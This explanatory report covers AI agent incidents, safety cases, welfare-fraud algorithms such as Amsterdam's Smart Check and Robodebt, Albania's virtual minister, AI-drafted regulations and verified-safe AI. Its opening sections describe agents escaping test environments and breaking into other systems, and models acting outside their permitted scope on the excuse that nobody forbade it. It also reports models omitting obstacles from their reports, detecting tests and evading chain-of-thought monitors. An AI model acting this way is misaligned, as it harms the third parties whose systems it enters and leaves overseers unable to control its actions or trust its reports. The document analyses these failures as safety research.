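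In 2026, AI agents also acted without authorisation in other people's systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (CNA, 2026) reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during security tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case of its own, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) noted that an experimental OpenAI model also got into an Australian health system's database.

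OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The complaint also alleges access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

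Eighty losses of control can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of test runs. The count of school buses that Waymo's cars passed has a similar limitation. The kind of failure is more useful to know. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is doing difficult work competently, so training that only makes it more competent won't prevent such break-ins.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. In simulated exercises, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Its stated reasons included that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without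 OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted this way partly because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It shelved the model in late September because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or report accurately what it had done. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a job. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. If training rewards an agent for getting past obstacles, the agent may treat a missing permission as another obstacle to get past.

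OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, so a supervisor who relies on those reports would not know what to check.

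The California complaint mentions power grids and hospitals as possible targets of cyberattacks. Grid and hospital operators therefore have to consider agents they never chose to use, as well as any they might use.

### What high-reliability engineering would require

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI developers should adopt the practices of other engineering fields. He imagined hundreds of pages specifying particular behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had earlier worked as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and instruments for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

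As he describes it, those engineers knew exactly what the device had to do and in what conditions. They could also explain how it worked, with models that ranged from the tolerances of each component to the performance of the whole device. They designed tests to produce many measurements to compare with the models' predictions, because a mismatch would reveal something they had overlooked, while a pass alone would teach them much less.

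Byrnes thinks the first requirement already fails for the most advanced agents. His example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs an innovative company by itself. Such an agent would be valuable because it would do things its owners had not thought of. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for Amazon's later cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist.

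Byrnes argues that specifying only what an agent must not do does not solve the problem, because a capable agent will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it follows to the letter. If an agent could reliably follow the spirit of the prohibitions, the list could be one line long, but nobody knows how to build such an agent. The UK institute's tests fit this argument well. "Nobody explicitly forbade it" is a loophole in the letter of a rule, and "it is harmless" is the agent's own judgement of the rule's spirit.

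One reader objected that engineers could still make AI extremely reliable at narrower tasks and build on those. Byrnes replied that reliability is different from robustness. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but fail at speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but doubts that this reliability will carry over to unfamiliar situations unless developers come to understand the models far better.

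Byrnes's argument is weaker for the jobs that infrastructure operators might soon give to an agent. In a control room, they could restrict it to reading measurements and drafting switching plans, and specify exactly what a good plan contains. Engineers could then test it in conditions close to those of its use. But each added tool or duty takes the agent further from what they tested. Byrnes still calls the engineers' standards the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, though he admits he doesn't know how to meet them. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is one attempt to meet them, using mathematical proof.

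### Whether slow adoption is enough protection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the reliability metrics, are less worried about a sudden leap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations must first learn how a tool fails. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes flagged sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

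Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system must prove itself in less important work before anyone gives it control of something critical. Byrnes would answer that success in minor work is weak evidence about major work if the conditions differ enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also want audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can reach, so they don't rely on its record alone. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent's powers grow in steps small enough that its conduct at one stage helps predict its conduct at the next.

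Power companies and aviation regulators have mostly behaved as *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. As far as is publicly known, people still approve any switching that a learned system proposes for a transmission grid. The FAA's rapid expansion of SMART is a partial exception.

However, caution by those who adopt AI does not protect everyone. Hugging Face was not using the agents that attacked it, and the Australian health system had not given an experimental model control of its records. In both cases, the developer was still testing the AI.

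### Safety cases for frontier models

Leading developers plan to combine several protections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defence against a model with the wrong aims. Training should give the model the right aims, and monitoring and restricted access should limit the damage if training fails. Developers would then use evidence about both to argue in a safety case that the system is safe, as makers of other critical systems do.

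In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to try. For still more capable systems, the developer can rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

In 2025 Anthropic published an early example of a safety case for an AI model, a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, based on the model's limited abilities, its behaviour in tests and the company's monitoring. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed. A safety case for a braking system would compare an estimated failure rate with a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per hour, but Anthropic had no measured rate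 of sabotage and no accepted limit for it.

The first argument has since weakened as models have become more capable. Thezvi reports that OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity, so the company can't easily claim that the model is unable to do serious harm in that area. Arguments from trust depend on tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and turned up the pollution controls.

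The argument therefore depends more on monitoring and containment. A monitor that misses one harmful attempt in 100 reduces the harm a hundredfold only if its misses are random. Unlike a brake, which can fail whether or not anyone is watching, a capable agent might attempt harm only when the monitor is likely to miss it.

OpenAI's monitoring has had gaps of this sort. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed the company's internal monitoring system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

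Containment depends less on the model's conduct. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after one gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out. They found unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. But blocking internet access is easier in training than in service, where customers want agents that can browse, send messages and change records.

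## Government decisions: when there is no agreed right answer

Engineers can compare a collision-avoidance network with its table, and a grid operator can see whether a line is overloaded. Officials who decide which welfare claims to investigate have no similar standard for checking a learned system. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether an application looks suspicious, and voters disagree about how many honest people a city may investigate to find one wrong claim. Better training can't settle these disputes because they are about what the system should do.

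Harm can also stay hidden longer than it does on a road. According to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities spent two decades scoring benefit recipients for fraud risk with a spreadsheet and a short program. People with high scores often faced extra checks, including unannounced home visits. In a major European city, an automated system picked out hundreds of people a year for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports found that few of them realised a program had selected them. People who don't know this can't complain about the program, so the office that runs it hears little about its mistakes.

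A government also owes people reasons for a decision and a way to challenge it. Even if an AI system decided 99 per cent of cases correctly, the government would still have to give people in the other 1 per cent a way to have the decision corrected.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning system that would take over the first screening. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find more wrong applications among them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In one document, it projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from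 debt collection.

MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis separately. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

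Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as her total assets, the number of addresses on file and whether she had received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that people can inspect, called an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form, such a model adds up a separate contribution f from each fact and a constant b, then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

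score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅)))

Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −0.3, an applicant's three addresses add 0.4, her assets add 0.3 and everything else comes to −0.1. The total is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57, so the model flags her. Without the 0.4 from her addresses, she would have scored 0.48. If two of those addresses are a clerical error, she has something specific to contest, which she would not have with a large neural network.

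The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The correct answers in this data were earlier officials' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too ready to find fault with one group, the model could learn to do the same, and testing it against those judgements would not reveal the bias. An office also learns little about wrong claims it never investigated. It could investigate a random sample to find out, but that would mean searching the affairs of people nobody suspects.

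### One model, four answers about fairness

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
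| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those whose applications were sound | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

All the rows describe the same decisions. The first three suggest that the model was biased against foreign applicants, but the last suggests that it was biased against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake than one on a foreign applicant.

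The rows give conflicting results because the experts considered a different share of applications worth investigating in each group. The table implies about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. A simpler example shows how such a difference makes the measures conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and in both groups half of all flags are right and the model catches 60 per cent of wrong claims.

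- In the first group, 200 people have made wrong claims. The model catches 120 of them, and since half its flags are right, it also flags 120 honest people. That is 15 per cent of the 800 honest members.
- In the second group, 100 people have made wrong claims. The model catches 60 and flags 60 honest people, or 6.7 per cent of 900.

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet an honest member of the first is more than twice as likely to be investigated. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in 2017. If p is the share of wrong claims in a group, v the share of flags that are right and c the share of wrong claims caught, then

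share of honest people flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If p differs between two groups but v and c are the same for both, the model must flag a larger share of honest people in one group than in the other, unless it makes no mistakes. An official could raise the score needed to flag someone in the first group until only 53 of its honest members were flagged. But she would then catch fewer of that group's wrong claims and hold the two groups to different standards.

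Mathematically, no model can achieve perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. An office still has to decide which of the remaining gaps matters most, and it can't settle that question with data.

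Amsterdam chose the second row of the table. It wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on each group, because it had considered how those investigations affect people. By that measure, the first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. Unusually, the city then measured its own caseworkers in the same way and found that they were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

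### The correction and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had made wrong claims. If each wrong claim counts as 0.8 of a case and each of the 40 sound claims as 1.3, the model learns from the equivalent of 48 wrong claims and 52 sound ones. The city made the opposite change for Western applicants.

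This worked on the earlier applications. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. The city therefore told citizens in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

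However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. So had the gap between full-time parents and people without children, which nobody in the city was measuring. This may be because nationality was not one of the model's inputs. Reweighting could only change the influence of facts correlated with nationality, and that affects everyone who shares those facts.

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications in the pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June–August 2023. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

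The system flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. Suppose that 7 per cent of live applications deserved investigation, and that the scores were accurate for a half-and-half mix. The threshold score of 0.56 would then mean odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. In live use the odds would fall to 7/93 of that, or about 0.1 to 1, so only 9 per cent of applications at the threshold would deserve investigation. The city could have corrected for this by raising the threshold.

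It is less clear why the bias reversed, but chance may explain some of it. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't rule out a smaller one. The city had a similar difficulty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted another 12 months of testing.

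The published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model, which affects the comparison with people. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a caseworker did, but according to the technical analysis, the model replaced that first check entirely, so the city could no longer compare the model's biases with those of caseworkers.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

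### Was stopping the right decision?

After piloting Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to a process that its own tests had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds that hard to accept, and Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold machines to a higher standard than officials. By the same reasoning, Waymo's cars should be compared with human drivers rather than perfect ones, and they injure far fewer people than human drivers do. A similar comparison doesn't favour Smart Check, which did no better than the caseworkers on anything that mattered in the pilot.

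Other critics would have objected even to a model that worked. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, persuaded the city to use fewer facts and leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked for the experiment to end. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. She thought that questions such as what counts as justified profiling were political, and that officials couldn't answer them by completing a checklist.

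Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a system can be fair to migrants and to women but still be unfair to migrant women. Testing every combination of groups quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, four age bands, three nationality groups (Dutch, other Western and non-Western) and three kinds of parental status make 72 combinations, and 1,600 applications would provide only about 22 for each. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them. If that system made a mistake, someone would receive an unnecessary letter.

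### Two disasters, only one with a learned system

Amsterdam took such care partly because of a national scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed a flagged claim could not see why the model had flagged it, so they could hardly correct its errors.

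Fixed rules that anyone can read do not guarantee good government decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme used such rules from 2015 to 2019. A program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared this with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the average was higher, the agency demanded repayment unless the person could prove it wrong.

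Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The program spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so counts A$13,000 of undeclared income in the months when she earned nothing. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings, and Australian law required the agency to use what they earned in each fortnight. The scheme raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people, and the royal commission that reported on it in 2023 called it neither fair nor legal.

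Robodebt followed a fixed rule, with no learning or unpredictable behaviour. A verifier could have proved that the program averaged incomes correctly for every possible input. The fault was in the specification, which wrongly assumed that income arrives evenly, and the program applied that assumption consistently to everyone. An advantage of a fixed rule is that a lawyer can read it and find the error. Several lawyers did so early on, but the government kept using the rule.

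### What reasons and appeals can do

People in both countries could appeal. In the Netherlands, officials took the law to mean that a family with a small mistake in its paperwork might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019, so parents who appealed often lost. In Australia, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled several times in 2017 that an average did not prove a debt. The government neither challenged his rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so a successful appeal helped the person who brought it, but few others heard about it.

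An appeal system can protect people from a faulty program only if someone has to correct the program when appeals succeed. Even then, appeals are a poor measure of how often the program is wrong. If an office wrongly cuts 1,000 people's benefits and 50 of them appeal and win, counting successful appeals understates the errors twentyfold. Officials could measure the error rate better by re-examining a random sample of decisions without knowing what the program recommended. If they found no errors in 300 decisions, the 3/t rule would put the error rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Two officials could also judge each case separately, and the share of cases on which they disagreed would show how often there is no agreed answer.

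An appeal is also of little use to someone who can't find out what to dispute. A Dutch ministry refused to publish the indicators in SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for fraud. It argued that lawbreakers would then know exactly which data to watch, according to AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens*. An applicant who knew that extra addresses raised her score might indeed leave some out. But a court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a refused phone contract, that a company must explain in understandable terms how someone's data led to an automated result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

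Smart Check's design would have made such an explanation fairly easy. An applicant could have learned that her three addresses put her over the threshold. She might then have asked why moving house often should count against anyone. The formula reflects only that past investigators found more fault with people like her, which doesn't answer her question. A person has to defend using that fact and have the authority to stop using it.

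### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appeared to go much further than Amsterdam. On 11 September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would be minister for public procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and building work. He said Diella would assess every bid and make Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported Rama's statement that Diella would award all public contracts, and noted that the government had released no details about human oversight or protection against manipulation.

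Diella's title seems to carry no legal power. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to sit in parliament, which requires being an adult citizen. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and that the government never planned to leave procurement to Diella alone. According to news reports at the time, a presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If those reports are right, a human politician is accountable for whatever Diella does.

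More than a year later, Diella is not publicly known to have decided any tenders. It helps citizens obtain documents through the government's website, e-Albania, where it began as a chatbot in January 2025. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (November 2026) reports that the government claims more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents for Diella, and presents procurement as a new task.

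Officials have given several dates for the start of AI in procurement. In March 2026 Rama wanted the reform finished by 2027 (NOA, *Rama*, 2026). By about May, he said, local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had approved them, so building could begin (Albeu, *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*). According to a headline on 7 October, the economy minister promised a start "within autumn" (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*). But the government's own account of her plans gives the date as autumn of next year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). That page is undated but most likely from 2026, which would make it autumn 2027. The later date also fits Rama's November announcement that work on the new system was beginning and that it would appear in the next year's budget (Albeu,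 *Rama on the new procurement model*), so the headline probably left out "next year".

The plans have also become more modest, and AI is now meant to analyse risks and prepare documents. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama has announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for particular procurement processes and promises that anyone with doubts will be able to check each step by hand. Such checks would be a better safeguard than an incorruptible minister, because losing bidders have good reason to look for mistakes.

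Prosecutors have been investigating the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, over allegedly rigged contracts. In December 2025 they obtained restrictions on eight people, and the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025). Neither had been formally charged when Koha reported on the case about a month later. Senior officials are accused of steering tenders to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Investigators have seized more than €40 million, but no one has been convicted, and the contracts under suspicion do not include Diella's own development, according to 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher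 la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for embezzlement. The public evidence doesn't establish that, but it gives people a reason to ask who controls the software.

Software can't be bribed, but the people who write its instructions, choose its data and draft the tenders can be. An official who wants a particular firm to win a road contract could require bidders to have completed three similar roads in the same district, knowing that only that firm has done so. Diella could then assess every bid correctly against the requirements and still give the firm the contract. To prevent that, someone would have to decide whether the requirement was reasonable before the bids came in.

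### Drafting safety rules with a language model

The US Department of Transportation has considered using AI at an even earlier stage, to write regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft them with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. One of the employees said staff had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

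The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted a complete draft ready for White House review within 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first version. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee recalled that the sample it produced looked like a proposed rule but appeared to lack the text of the regulation.

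An error in a safety rule spreads further than an error in one aircraft, because every manufacturer that follows the rule will repeat the error. Employees would check the drafts, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. Automation bias would also make their checks weaker than they look. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, but with a lot of scepticism.

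US law does provide a test for such rules. An agency must publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and justify its final decision, and a court can strike down a rule that is not "reasonable and reasonably explained" (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). The Transportation Department failed this test in 1983, when the Supreme Court overturned its decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court found that the department had not explained why it rejected an airbags-only requirement.

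Agencies must by law explain their reasoning, but a language model can easily write a polished justification for a choice that no official thought through. Newhouse (2026) reports in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that by July critics were worried AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former officials also warned that courts might overturn the resulting rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But courts act only when somebody sues, and a company is more likely to sue over a rule that costs it money than over one that is too weak to protect passengers.

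### Could reliable systems still erode public control?

Even if all these faults were fixed and governments had AI that did exactly what officials asked, people could still lose control of their institutions, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that this could happen without any AI turning hostile and without a sudden leap in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and laws, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Those people can resist by striking, refusing orders or leaking documents. If AI does this work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to adopt it, and those that hold back fall behind. Governments would then depend less on their citizens' cooperation, and might draw more of their revenue from companies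 that run on AI. The process could reinforce itself, because people with less economic weight would have less political influence to slow it down. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

Some of the cases above show this kind of friction. The public knows about the plan to draft rules with Gemini because six employees talked to reporters. One transportation official predicted that people will end up overseeing "AI-to-AI interactions" and said that many see humans as a "choke point". A department run that way would be faster, but fewer people would be in a position to object.

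*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two versions of this argument, including Kulveit's, and objects that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Amsterdam's experience supports this objection, since the city reversed its adoption of the system when the results were disappointing. But Amsterdam had no rival that would overtake it if it stopped, and competing armies or companies might find stopping much harder.

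Another common reply is that reliable AI would solve the problem. If everyone had an assistant that served her interests, it could warn her that she was losing influence and help her resist. Kulveit argued in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), that such replies tend to hide the hard part of the problem instead of solving it. Even with excellent advice, a citizen has less bargaining power if the state no longer needs her taxes or her labour.

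Nobody has measured this process, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, such as with states that live on oil revenue and depend little on taxpayers. The least speculative part of the argument is about whether a government can still reverse a decision to use AI. Groot Wassink could cancel Smart Check in one council meeting because the city still had caseworkers who knew the job and could take it over again. If the city had dismissed them years earlier, it would have had to keep using a system it distrusted while it trained their replacements.

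## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: proofs about AI and the world it acts in

People can check some answers without knowing how anyone found them. A computer may need years to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very long number, but anybody with a calculator program can multiply them to check the answer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed dealing with advanced AI in a similar way. The AI could work out its plans by any method, but nobody would act on a plan until a simpler program had checked a proof that the plan is safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, committed £59 million to a programme to try out the idea in places such as power grids, but has since cancelled the programme's central part.

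Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testers can miss a serious fault however long they look. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple's colleagues include Russell and Tegmark, who helped write the 2016 research agenda, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex.

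### A model, a specification and a verifier

The approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that uses the world model to check whether an action meets the specification. It may produce a proof that the action never breaks a requirement, or an upper limit on the chance that it will.

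The world model lets the proof cover the world the software acts in, as well as the software itself. Bak and Tran's study of collision avoidance used a small world model, which described how two aircraft move. Dalrymple and colleagues want models that cover much more of the world, though a model only has to describe whatever could affect whether the requirements are met.

Modellers can sometimes estimate probabilities, for example from weather records. When they have no basis for a probability (what economists call Knightian uncertainty), they can instead list every possibility they consider realistic. The verifier must then show that the action is safe in all of them.

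Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the quality of each part. A world model that is an unexplained neural network ranks low, and one that experts have fully audited ranks much higher. Verifiers range from improvised tests, at level 1, to proofs short enough for people to read, at level 10. Only levels 8 to 10 provide a strong guarantee. Below level 8, a tester can't calculate how much the tests have left uncovered.

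### One day on a local grid

Suppose an AI system schedules 100 home batteries in a neighbourhood supplied by a single transformer with a limit of 500 kilowatts (kW). Charging the batteries when electricity is cheap saves money, but charging too many at once could overload the transformer. Each day the AI proposes how much every battery should charge or discharge in each of the next 48 half-hours.

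The world model calculates the load on the transformer in each half-hour:

load = household demand + battery charging

Discharging counts as negative charging. The model also tracks the energy in each battery. The modellers estimate from past records that household demand at 1 p.m. follows a bell curve with a mean of 300 kW and a standard deviation of 20 kW.

The specification requires every battery to stay within its safe charge range, and the chance of overloading the transformer at any time that day to be below one in a million.

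The verifier can divide this allowance among the half-hours, as the designer of a braking system divides a failure limit among its parts. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for each half-hour is enough:

48 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ < 10⁻⁶

On a bell curve, the chance of being more than 5.5 standard deviations above the mean is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. At 1 p.m. that threshold is 300 + 5.5 × 20 = 410 kW, which leaves 90 kW for charging. If the AI proposes 120 kW, demand above 380 kW would cause an overload, and the chance of that is about 3 in 100,000. The verifier rejects the schedule and reports which half-hour failed. The AI moves 30 kW of charging to 3 p.m., when demand is lower, and resubmits the schedule.

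The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI found the schedule. For harder problems, the AI would have to supply a proof along with its answer. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check it. The verifier's check of the schedule covers the whole day and every level of demand in the model, whereas the safety shield in the power-grid study simulated only the next step.

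It also makes the assumptions explicit, so a regulator, or a resident with an electric car, can dispute the figure of 20 kW.

### What "one in a million" covers

The guarantee holds only if the model is right. An event with a chance of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ per half-hour happens about once in 3,000 years, so no record of demand is long enough to confirm the figure. Real demand may not follow a bell curve so far from its mean. For example, an energy company might introduce a tariff that leads 80 electric cars to start charging in the same minute, adding 560 kW at 7 kW each.

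Suppose the engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits a hazard like this. If they assume the worst, that an omitted hazard always leads to harm, then

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm if the model is right + chance that the model omits a hazard

= 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

So a proof that the risk is at most one in a million supports an overall claim of only about one in a hundred. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would leave the total risk at about 1 per cent, while halving the doubt about the model would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent.

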